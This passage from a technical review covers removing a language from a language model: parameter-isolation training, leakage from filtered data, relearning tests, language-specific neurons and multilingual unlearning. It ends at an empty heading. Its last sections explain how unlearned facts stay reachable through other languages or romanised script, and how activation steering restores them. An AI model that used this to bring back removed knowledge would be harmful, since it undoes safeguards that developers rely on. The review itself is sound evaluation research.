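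In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). With filtering, leakage is always 1, because the model learns from every missed story in the ordinary way. To match SGTM in this run, a filter could miss only about one Spanish token in 740.

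Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Even at 0.02, the model would have learned no more Spanish than if a filter had missed 0.8 percent of the Spanish text.

These figures may be somewhat too low. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without the correction for extremely low probabilities, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. Only the SGTM models, not the ordinary ones, had parameters deleted. If the deletion itself raised the Spanish loss in the way the correction is meant to undo, the SGTM models would seem to have learned less Spanish than they had.

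Leakage was lower in larger models, across four sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters. It fell even though each layer had the same number of Spanish parameters at every size, so their share of the layer's neurons dropped from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. The largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of more training. If the trend continued, SGTM would protect a large commercial model better than it did these, but such models are thousands of times larger than any Shilov and colleagues tested.

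### Why unlabelled Spanish goes to the right place

Cloud and colleagues use an effect they call absorption to explain why SGTM should do better than a filter that misses the same stories, even though SGTM lets unlabelled stories change any parameter. Training on labelled Spanish builds Spanish abilities in the Spanish parameters. When the model later trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, those parameters are active and already let it predict much of the text correctly. The remaining errors are smaller, so training does less to build Spanish abilities in the other parameters.

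If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the pressure to raise that token's score is $1-p$. If the kept parameters alone would give a Spanish word a probability of 0.1, the pressure would be 0.9. Once the Spanish parameters have raised the probability to 0.9, the pressure is only 0.1.

On this account, absorption can happen only if the Spanish parameters help predict unlabelled text. A comparison in the tree-story experiment supports this. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with two separate feed-forward networks in each layer, one for labelled tree stories and one for everything else. Unlabelled tree stories never reached the first network, so only the second learned from them. Deleting the first network made the model better at predicting tree stories, unless the researchers had labelled every tree story.

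Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model they had trained with perfect labels. They gave it new, unlabeled stories in both languages and measured the size of the gradients for each group of parameters relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories mainly affected the Spanish parameters, and English stories mainly affected the others. The Spanish parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English.

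Dividing the gradient by the size of the parameters makes this evidence harder to interpret. Suppose the Spanish parameters have a size of 10 and a gradient of 1, while the others have a size of 100 and a gradient of 2. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.02, so the Spanish parameters would change more relative to their size, even though the others receive the larger gradient.

Spanish text also produced gradients in the kept parameters almost as large as those from English text, which seems inconsistent with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size. For example, successive Spanish stories might push a kept weight in opposite directions and leave it about where it started. They have not tested this, so the low leakage is stronger evidence for absorption than the gradients are.

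The pattern of missing labels may matter too. Shilov and colleagues removed labels at random, so the unlabelled Spanish stories were just like the labelled ones, and the Spanish parameters suited both equally well. A real classifier makes more systematic mistakes. It might recognise ordinary Spanish but miss slang or Spanish phrases inside an English page, and the Spanish parameters might work less well for those.

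Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that absorption may extend beyond the labelled examples. In a 303-million-parameter model, they confined learning from the single token "California" to one number in the model's internal activity. After training, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those tokens there. It is still unclear how far this applies to text that the labelling missed. Roland and colleagues found that their version of gradient routing beat filtering when half the labels were missing, but they leave errors that depend on the content of the text to future work.

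### What the Spanish experiment leaves open

Shilov and colleagues ran the relearning test only in their biology experiment, not on Spanish. The SGTM model there relearned about as slowly as a filtered one. That result doesn't transfer directly to Spanish, because labelled biology text could not change the embeddings in the biology experiment. In the Spanish model, the embeddings were trained on 718 million tokens of Spanish, and the deletion left them in place. They might record, for instance, which Spanish word fragments are used in similar ways. Retraining could build on that information, while a filtered model would have to learn it from scratch.

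The low leakage shows that the embeddings can't produce much Spanish by themselves. They could still speed up relearning, and retraining the existing models on Spanish would test this with little compute.

The stories are also an easy test. They use a small vocabulary and simple sentences, and 64 neurons per layer might not be enough to hold the Spanish of novels, laws and newspapers. If the Spanish parameters had too little capacity, they would predict unlabelled Spanish less well, and more Spanish would leak into the rest of the model.

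The experiment kept only English, so it doesn't show what would happen to Portuguese or Italian. A model that learned all four languages might use the Spanish parameters for unlabelled Portuguese text, and deleting them would then remove some of its ability in Portuguese. The labelled retain set could protect against this by training the model on Portuguese without the Spanish parameters, but nobody has tried it.

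Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, which is a poor test of understanding. The model might still understand the gist of a Spanish story, especially because Spanish and English share many word roots.

### Sharing more between sources

Confining Spanish to its own parameters also limits what the rest of the model can learn from Spanish text. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue that gradient routing and SGTM stop a model from learning jointly across its sources. This slightly overstates the problem for SGTM, because the Spanish parameters build on what the others have learned from English, and unlabelled text can train both. But labelled Spanish never improves the parameters that are kept. A model trained on astronomy only in labelled Spanish would lose most of what it learned about astronomy when the developer deleted the Spanish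 parameters.

In their alternative, every document updates a shared set of neurons, called the backbone, and a small set assigned to that document's source, called its sink. They trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article's sink consisted of 100 neurons chosen pseudo-randomly from the pool.

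A fact that appears in only one article tends to end up stored in that article's sink. The backbone also starts to learn the fact, but updates from all the other articles interfere, while few other articles affect the sink. Once the sink predicts the fact, training stops reinforcing it in the backbone, and what the backbone had learned fades. Facts found in many articles are constantly reinforced and stay in the backbone. Switching off a sink removed the facts unique to its article and kept shared ones, much as retraining without the article did.

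Ghosal and colleagues did not try to remove a language, and their explanation suggests that it would be harder. If each Spanish document were its own source, Spanish grammar would appear in all of them and end up in the backbone, where nobody could delete it. Treating all Spanish text as one source would avoid that. But the method relies on interference from other text to keep source-specific knowledge out of the backbone, and that interference would be weaker if Spanish made up half of the training text, as it did in the TinyStories experiment.

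Roland and colleagues have also moved away from languages. They used separate modules for story topics and for technical subjects such as virology.

### A guarantee for mixture-of-experts models

*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) works with languages, but it aims to improve one without disturbing another. Suppose two languages, such as Spanish and English, never use the same experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The paper proves that training only the Spanish experts, with everything else frozen, leaves the model's behaviour in English exactly the same, however long the training lasts.

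The proof works layer by layer for an English token. The token's embedding is frozen, so the first layer's router receives the same input as before and picks the same experts. Those experts have not changed, so the layer's output is the same. The second layer then receives the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

The same reasoning applies to deletion. If no English token ever uses the Spanish experts, removing them can't affect English. This would be a stronger guarantee than SGTM offers, since SGTM has to train the rest of the model to work without the removed part. But it wouldn't guarantee that the model loses its Spanish, because the attention heads, embeddings and any shared experts would stay, and in an ordinary model all of these would have been trained on Spanish text.

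The condition is also strict, because a single English token sent to a Spanish expert breaks it. In GPT-OSS, different target languages relied on mostly the same experts, so a developer would probably have to enforce the separation during training.

### Whether removal has to start before training

One reason for the view that clean removal needs preparation is that models easily recover what they have unlearned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against this view. It trained a model on English and French, then on English alone, and periodically measured how much training the model needed to relearn French.

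After a short period of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately. Its internal representations had not yet changed much, so this was the same kind of suppression that unlearning methods produce. After roughly ten times as much English-only training, the representations had changed, and the model relearned French almost as slowly as a model that had only ever learned English.

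On the relearning test, a language can come close to disappearing from a finished model if the developer just keeps training without it for long enough. This requires no special parameters, unlearning method or added noise. The result is consistent with the idea that robust removal takes a lot of computation, because the extra training takes computation too. That training would also erode any other ability missing from the new text, so the developer would have to include text covering everything the model is supposed to keep.

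SGTM still has an advantage when Spanish is hard to identify. Continued training removes a language only if the new text leaves it out. If a classifier mislabels some Spanish text as English, training on it would keep reinforcing the model's Spanish.

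## How much of a language survives when its training text is filtered out

Researchers judge unlearning, distillation and gradient routing by how closely the resulting model resembles one trained from scratch on data filtered to exclude the language. This comparison is easiest to interpret if the filtered model has no ability in the language. But it may have quite a lot, because filters miss some text and the remaining languages may resemble the excluded one.

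### Foreign text in "English" training data

In 2021, several groups reported that models trained on English did surprisingly well in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that the models' training text had included those languages. They ran a language classifier over six collections of text commonly used to train English models and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One of them, C4, had already been through a filter meant to keep only English.

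Languages other than English made up only 0.78 percent of the training text of RoBERTa, an English model, and no single one made up more than 0.15 percent. These estimates are rough. When the researchers checked by hand 200 lines labeled as non-English in a collection of stories, they found that 55 were English, many of them snippets of dialogue.

The small amounts of non-English text still seem to have mattered. T5, another English model, identified parts of speech in German and Portuguese better than a model deliberately trained on many languages. RoBERTa's accuracy in a language depended more on how much of that language was in its training text than on how similar it was to English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that no model trained at scale is truly monolingual, but they didn't retrain any models on cleaner text to confirm the cause.

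In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They found that 1.4 percent of the passages mixed English with one of 44 other languages. The text also contained more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, which nobody had included on purpose. In a sample of 100 passages mixing English and French, about a fifth contained translations, and another fifth were English passages that gave names or references in French.

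They then trained smaller models on the same kind of text, removing first the passages with translations, then the other bilingual passages, and finally everything that wasn't English. They replaced the removed text with other text, so every model of a given size saw the same amount. The table shows how well the models translated French, German, Italian and Spanish into English without any examples in the prompt. The scores are in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

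| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score without the translations, which were only 0.5 percent of its training text. The larger model lost little. Even when trained only on "English" text, it kept almost three-quarters of its score, but only for languages written in the Latin script.

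Briakou and colleagues suggest that the larger model made better use of the foreign text their filter missed, of similarities between the languages, or both. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who uses a filtered model as the standard. If larger models learn more from the same leftover text, a filter that prevents a small model from learning Spanish may not prevent a large one from doing so.

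Recent models can also translate some languages outside their claimed range. In examples from *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 translated a sentence from Balinese and Claude Opus 4.6 translated one from Akan.

### Removing only the bilingual documents

A newer experiment separates the effect of mixed-language documents from that of ordinary foreign text. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus either French, German or Spanish, starting from 60 billion tokens of each language. For some models, they first removed every document containing more than one language, about 2 percent of the total.

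After filtering, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents with translations, such as dictionaries and theses with bilingual abstracts, raised it to 20.2. Putting back the much larger number of documents that merely mixed languages raised it only to 12.4.

Removing the bilingual documents hurt understanding much less than translation. Scores on reasoning and comprehension tests barely changed. On questions that involved two languages, the average score fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one test and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 on another. Translation suffered partly because the model often failed to switch languages. When asked to translate into German, it wrote German only 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent before.

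These models still trained on billions of tokens of each language, so they don't count as filtered. But the results show that a low translation score is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand a language. They also suggest that the kind of text a filter misses can matter as much as the amount. For example, a filter that discards pages written mainly in Spanish would keep an English page with a few Spanish translations, and such pages are especially useful for connecting Spanish words to English ones.

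### What a model can infer from the languages it keeps

Even a perfect filter can't remove what other languages have in common with the missing one. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nine languages and tested throughout training how well it translated single words. It first learned to translate words that use the same tokens in both languages, such as "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, by copying them. Copying sometimes led to errors, as when the model translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable" because both words start with "irr". It began to translate words with no tokens in common only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

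A model that has never seen Spanish could use the same shortcut if it knows Portuguese. Recognising the words would also give it some of the grammar. *Decoupled Vocabulary Learning Enables Zero-Shot Translation from Unseen Languages* (2024) points out that many languages mark tense, gender and case on the words themselves, so a model can partly understand a sentence without knowing the language's syntax.

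Invented languages illustrate how much familiar vocabulary helps. In *ConlangBench* (2026), open-weight models failed to write meaningful sentences in Klingon, whose vocabulary was made up for *Star Trek*. Larger models came progressively closer to correct sentences in Interlingua, which was built from existing European languages. GPT-5.5 translated "A woman is reading" into Klingon perfectly, so a capable enough model can learn an unfamiliar vocabulary too. But both languages appear on the web, so these results don't show what a model could do without having seen either.

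The closest evidence on related languages comes from Romansh, a language of Switzerland with several written varieties. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on translations that included four of these varieties, then tested it on two others. They scored translations into German with chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With no dictionary or examples in the prompt, training raised the score from 0.22 to 0.46 on the varieties in the training data and from 0.24 to 0.42 on the two left out, so most of the improvement carried over to them.

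Spanish and Portuguese are separate languages, so the benefit would probably be smaller, but it could still be large. If a developer filtered out all Spanish text and kept Portuguese, the model could probably understand a lot of Spanish, since it would recognise many words and much of the grammar. It would be worse at writing Spanish, because it would have to guess where Spanish spelling and word endings differ from Portuguese ones.

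Korean is unrelated to English and has its own script, so it is much easier to keep from a model that knows only English. English text contains Korean loanwords and names, such as "kimchi" and "Seoul", but seeing them in Latin letters doesn't teach a model to read them in Korean script. The model would learn that mainly from English pages that also print the Korean spelling, and a developer could find those pages by searching for Korean characters. A developer who wanted to remove Spanish couldn't use a similar search to find all the Portuguese text that helps a model learn it.

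### Learning a language from the prompt

A model can use a language it didn't learn in training if the prompt contains a description of that language. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) tests this with Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists have only recently documented and that models are assumed not to have been trained on. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then translates between Kalamang and English.

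Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of this material helped. They gave different parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares whole words.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
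| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, word list and extra translations | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the translated examples, although they made up less than a fifth of the book. A prompt with only a small selection of those examples, less than a hundredth as long as the book, scored 38.9 into Kalamang, better than the whole book. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use the grammatical explanations effectively for translation. They also criticised the original benchmark for using only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

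Newer work trains models to use such material better. Šnajdr and colleagues trained models on languages other than Kalamang, using reinforcement learning that rewarded translations close to the correct one. This raised the small model's score for translating English into Kalamang from 0.26 to 0.35. Removing the dictionary from both training and testing lowered the score to 0.26, while removing the grammar passages lowered it only to 0.33. With the full material, the model translated one Kalamang sentence as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", close to the correct "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". Without it, the model wrote that Rustam "sees and hears the sound".

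These scores show that a model can lack a language and still be good at learning one. They come from models with only 3 to 4 billion parameters, so they don't show the limit of what current models can do. Ordinary training on translations made the small model better at Romansh but worse than the original model at most of the unfamiliar languages, even when the prompt included dictionary entries and examples.

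*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tested a model trained only on artificial sequences. Its predictions of Wikipedia text in six languages improved steadily as it read more of the text, with its weights fixed. Foreign text that a filter missed can't explain this improvement, because the model had never trained on any human language. Even after reading a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted the text less well than modern language models do.

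### How much text it takes to add a language

Further training can teach a model a language more thoroughly than a prompt can, but how much text this takes depends on what counts as knowing the language. Körner and colleagues trained a model on nine languages, and its accuracy at choosing the correct verb form passed 90 percent in Spanish, Portuguese and three other European languages after about 600 million tokens of each. The model was learning these related languages together, so it might have needed more text to learn one of them alone.

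Developers who want a model to be useful in a new language often use far more. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes teaching an English model Persian using 55 to 60 billion Persian tokens, though less might have been enough. The training also included about 8 billion tokens of data similar to the model's original training data, to keep it from forgetting what it knew.

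Lee and colleagues used only about 8 million tokens in their Korean relearning test. The test therefore measured how quickly a model starts to recover Korean, and a filtered model that did badly on it might still learn Korean well with more text.

Someone restoring a language may not need translations either. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a Llama model's translation score rose from 16.84 to 24.81 BLEU after further training on text that was 80 percent Xhosa and included no translations. With translations, the score reached 24.88. Translations were very important when Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch, but they added little here, probably because this model already had connections between its languages and some knowledge of Xhosa.

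### What "as if never learned" can mean

A filtered model has a head start even on a language it has never seen. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, a model trained only on English learned French faster than a model with random weights, evidently because some of what it had learned from English was also useful for French. A model that has lost French "as if it had never learned it" should therefore keep this advantage, since removing it would damage the model's English.

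The size of the advantage depends on which languages the developer keeps. If a filtered model knows Portuguese, it should learn Spanish quickly, so a modified model could also relearn Spanish quickly and still pass the relearning test. Its Spanish would count as removed by the usual standard, but the removal would do little to stop someone who wanted to restore it. If an English-only model passed the same test for Korean, restoring the language would be much harder.

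Learning a second language also changes how a model represents its first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with models that learned English and one of eight other languages. It measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along contrasts such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than the English-only models did from each other. Deleting Korean vocabulary and grammar might therefore leave traces of Korean in how a model represents English.

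Few developers would care about such traces if they didn't help the model use or relearn Korean. But the comparison suggests a practical standard. A language is gone as if never learned when the modified model differs from filtered models by no more than they differ from each other, whether they are tested immediately, with a grammar book in the prompt, or after retraining. An exact match shouldn't be required, because even filtered models differ somewhat when they start from different random weights. A model that meets this standard for Spanish but keeps Portuguese would still understand a lot of Spanish.

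## Whether knowledge and reasoning disappear along with the language

Removing Korean from a model might also remove what the model learned by reading Korean, such as the details of a village festival that no English page describes. It might also make the model worse at reasoning in English, if the model uses the same parts to reason in both languages. Both risks depend on how the model gets from a question to an answer. If it works through a Korean question entirely in Korean, it would lose that reasoning along with the language, but if it first converts the question into a form shared by all its languages, it might lose only the ability to read and write Korean.

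### Reading, thinking and writing

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, looked for such a conversion. They gave two models questions in languages other than English, matched the activity in each layer to tokens in the model's vocabulary, and counted how many of those tokens were English. Most tokens were non-English in the first layers, English in the middle layers, and non-English again in the last layers.

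They proposed that early layers process the question, middle layers solve the task in a form close to English, and late layers produce the answer in the original language. This fits the finding that language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 cluster in the early and late layers. They also suggested that, within the middle layers, attention does the reasoning and the feed-forward networks supply the knowledge.

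To test the account, the researchers identified the neurons each language used. A neuron here is a row or column of a weight matrix. They measured how much a layer's output changed without a given neuron, and selected the neurons that mattered for every document in a sample of one language. Switching off these neurons, about 0.13 percent of the total, in a model called Vicuna lowered its average score for summarising news in four languages from 26.6 to 0.4. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

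They then switched off the neurons in one group of layers at a time in Vicuna and another model, Mistral, and gave both models four kinds of test. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost in English and, on average, in five other languages (four for the summary test).

| Test | Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
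| Reading comprehension | Early layers | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Reading comprehension | Middle layers | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Mathematics | Middle layers | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Mathematics | All except middle attention | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| Commonsense knowledge | Middle attention | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| Commonsense knowledge | Middle feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
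| Summaries | Late layers | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The mathematics results are the best evidence that a model can lose a language and still reason. Without any of its language-specific neurons except those in its middle attention heads, Mistral scored as well as before on English problems but about 30 percent lower on problems in other languages, such as French and Chinese. It could evidently still do the mathematics but had trouble working in those languages.

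The neurons in the middle layers also counted as language-specific, but switching them off did as much damage in English as in the other languages, or more, in most of the tests. Deleting every neuron that this method labels "French" could therefore damage the model's reasoning in English. The collapse after researchers deleted the shared core in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* is a more extreme case of the same problem.

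The evidence for the other stages is weaker. Switching off the feed-forward neurons lowered the score on the knowledge test by only about 2 points, and that test covers common sense rather than specific facts. If text were generated mostly in the late layers, switching off their neurons should have ruined the summaries, but it lowered Vicuna's score by about 1 point, compared with 26 when the researchers switched off neurons in every layer. They also used reading comprehension in Chinese to choose where each stage begins and ends, so one of the tests used to support the account was also used to define it.

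Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, also selected neurons by what the model loses without them, and their results were similarly mixed. Masking the neurons for English, Chinese or Vietnamese mainly hurt the targeted language but also did some damage to the others.

### How much language remains in the middle

The middle layers still represent which language a text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, gave Llama 3.2 1B the same sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the eighth of the model's 16 layers, the activity for 98 or 99 percent of sentences was closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the others. If the middle layers represented only meaning, a sentence and its translations would produce nearly the same activity.

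This is evidence against a strict division into language-specific and language-neutral layers, at least in a small model. But it doesn't show that the model's reasoning depends on the language signal, since information can be present without affecting the answer.

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated which directions in a model's activity distinguished its languages. They subtracted the activity along those directions in the middle layers, then put it back near the end so that the model would still answer in the right language. Average scores on mathematics problems in 11 languages rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The models' reasoning therefore didn't depend on the subtracted activity, which may even have hindered it.

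However, the subtraction moved the activity for other languages towards the activity for English. The models may have improved because they were working in something closer to English, rather than without any language. When the researchers subtracted more of the signal, the models increasingly replied in English. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so it only shows what a model can do without during one answer. Deleting a language would remove more than that.

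If the middle layers rely on whichever language dominated training, removing that language would be much riskier than removing Korean. In a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese took over the role in the middle layers that English plays in other models.

Similar activity in two languages is also not enough to show that the model could use one language's features in place of the other's. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features can look alike across languages without being interchangeable when the model reasons.

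### Neurons that carry content in and out

If a model converts each language into a shared form and back, some of its neurons should do the converting. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, searched for them in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how far it moved the model's activity towards a target:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(h_k + a_k v,\; c) - \cos(h_k,\; c)\Big]$$

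Here $h_k$ is a layer's activity on sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward network acts, $a_k$ is the neuron's output, $v$ is the direction in which the neuron pushes the activity, and $c$ is the target. The cosine is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a neuron that typically raises the cosine from 0.60 to 0.62 scores 0.02.

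The target for neurons that bring Italian into the shared form is the average activity on a set of sentences in both English and Italian. The target for neurons that turn the shared form back into Italian is the average on Italian sentences alone. Tezuka and Inoue looked for the first kind of neuron in the first 20 layers and the second kind in the last 12.

They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring inward neurons in Llama 3 8B, about 0.2 percent of the total, and asked it factual questions that it had answered well before. Its score had averaged about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. The score fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04.

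The facts were presumably still in the model, since these neurons help it interpret the question rather than store the answer. But it is strange that Italian and Dutch lost the most, because they produce activity close to that of English from the first layer and so should need the least conversion. One possible reason is that their inward neurons are hardly specific to them. The Italian and Dutch sets shared 75 percent of their combined neurons, and the neurons' activity barely depended on which language the model was reading. Switching them off may therefore have damaged the handling of questions in general. The main results give each language's score only with its own neurons off, so they don't show whether English scores fell too.

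The outward neurons, especially the highest-scoring ones, were more specific to one language. Tezuka and Inoue think that many of the language-specific neurons found in earlier work are outward neurons. If so, disabling them would mostly have affected writing, which would help explain why models could still read much of the language afterward.

### Culture neurons and language neurons

Some knowledge is closely tied to one language, such as its proverbs and its speakers' customs. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Danial Namazifard and Lukas Galke tried to separate this knowledge from the language itself. They collected 85 million tokens of text associated with six cultures, including idioms, poems, tests of local knowledge and answers to surveys about values. They then applied Tang and colleagues' entropy method to Wikipedia text to find language neurons,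 and to the new collection to find culture neurons.

On average, 57 percent of a culture's neurons were not among the neurons for its language. In Llama-3.1 8B, switching off only these neurons raised perplexity on text from the culture about 76 percent as much as switching off all the culture's neurons. Deleting the neurons specific to Persian would then leave in place most of what the model needs to predict a Persian proverb, for instance.

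The two collections differ in style and cultural content, which makes this less certain. One is an encyclopedia, and the other includes slang, dialects and poetry. A neuron that responds to informal Persian but not to encyclopedic Persian would count as purely cultural, even if it contained no knowledge of Iran. The method also takes only the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, so a neuron that fell just outside that range for language could count as purely cultural too.

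Namazifard and Galke measured only perplexity. To find out whether a model still knows about Persian customs after losing Persian, someone would have to remove the language and ask the model about the customs in English.

### Erasing a fact from every language

The opposite task, deleting a fact while keeping all the languages, is another way to find out how a model connects facts and languages. If the model stores each fact once, in a form that all its languages share, erasing the fact in English should erase it in the others too.

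In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Chaoyi Xiang and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model facts about 200 invented authors in one language, then trained it to forget two of them, using either the same language or another. They scored how closely its answers matched the correct ones in meaning, from 0 to 100. The table shows how the score changed for questions in the language the model had learned the facts in.

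| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well in the language the facts were learned in, but its effect across languages was very uneven. Unlearning in English cut scores by nearly half for facts learned in German and by more than half for facts learned in Turkish, but had no effect on facts learned in Chinese. Shared script and shared ancestry both seemed to help forgetting spread between languages.

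Before any unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when the researchers asked about them in English. Training it not to answer those English questions still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. The model must have been retrieving the facts when asked in English, even though it could rarely express them in that language. When the researchers asked in English and told it to answer in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points. A model that had learned the facts in English improved by 61 points on German questions when it could answer in English.

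To find the single change that recovered half the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in a Gemma model, Xiang and colleagues trained another copy of the model to forget different authors and recorded how this changed its activity on English questions. They then subtracted that change from the activity of the original unlearned model while it was answering. The change came from questions about other people, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts, which must still have been in the weights. Subtracting it also restored some of the facts in other languages.

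The researchers used the forgotten facts to choose the strength of the change, so the recovery figures are upper limits. They also needed the model from before the unlearning, and an attacker who had that model could ask it for the facts directly. The experiment is better evidence that the facts survived than that an attacker could easily retrieve them. The main unlearning method trained the model to answer "I don't know", which is likely to suppress facts rather than remove them, but two other methods gave similar results.

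In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught a model similar facts in ten languages. When they then made it unlearn facts in one language, the forgetting stayed mostly in that language, and similarity in syntax best predicted how far it spread. The damage to general ability was less predictable. Making the model forget two authors in Hindi raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in Farsi than in any other language, including Hindi.

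*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found almost the reverse. When researchers tried to block facts in one language, those facts became unavailable in the others too. The spread of forgetting evidently depends on both how the model learned a fact and how researchers blocked it, so none of these experiments can give a general rate.

### A test with 174 languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, checked many more ways of asking. Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script. They trained models from three families on facts in one language, unlearned the facts in that language, and measured the share of the original access that remained elsewhere:

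$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never learned}}}{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{never learned}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. If this probability is 0.9 before unlearning, 0.3 afterwards and 0.1 in a model that never learned the fact, then $R$ is 0.25.

They stopped the unlearning once it had removed about 95 percent of the access to the facts in the original language. With representation misdirection, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues had tried on Korean, only 18 percent of the other languages reached 90 percent removal, and the worst language kept 75 percent of its access. Gradient difference did better: 71 percent of the other languages reached 90 percent removal, and the worst kept 26 percent of its access. But it overshot, pushing the average probability of the answer below that of a model that had never learned the facts.

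Some of these remaining shares are percentages of a small original gain. Learning a fact in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 on average when both the question and the answer were in another language. The model may therefore still seldom produce the fact in a language that keeps 75 percent of its access.

An experiment within one language avoids that problem. People sometimes write Hindi in Latin letters instead of its usual script. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters and answers in the usual script. For one such question, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual script, the probability barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.955, so the unlearning had blocked the answer to the question in Latin letters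 without removing the fact.

Unlearning in every language did more damage to other facts and to the models' writing in many languages, so Skow and colleagues instead choose a few languages whose internal representations most closely match those of the rest. For invented facts, choosing three of six languages this way reduced the remaining access to those facts in the other three by 8 to 27 percent, compared with an average choice. For real news articles, the reduction was at most about 6 percent.

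### Which layers to change

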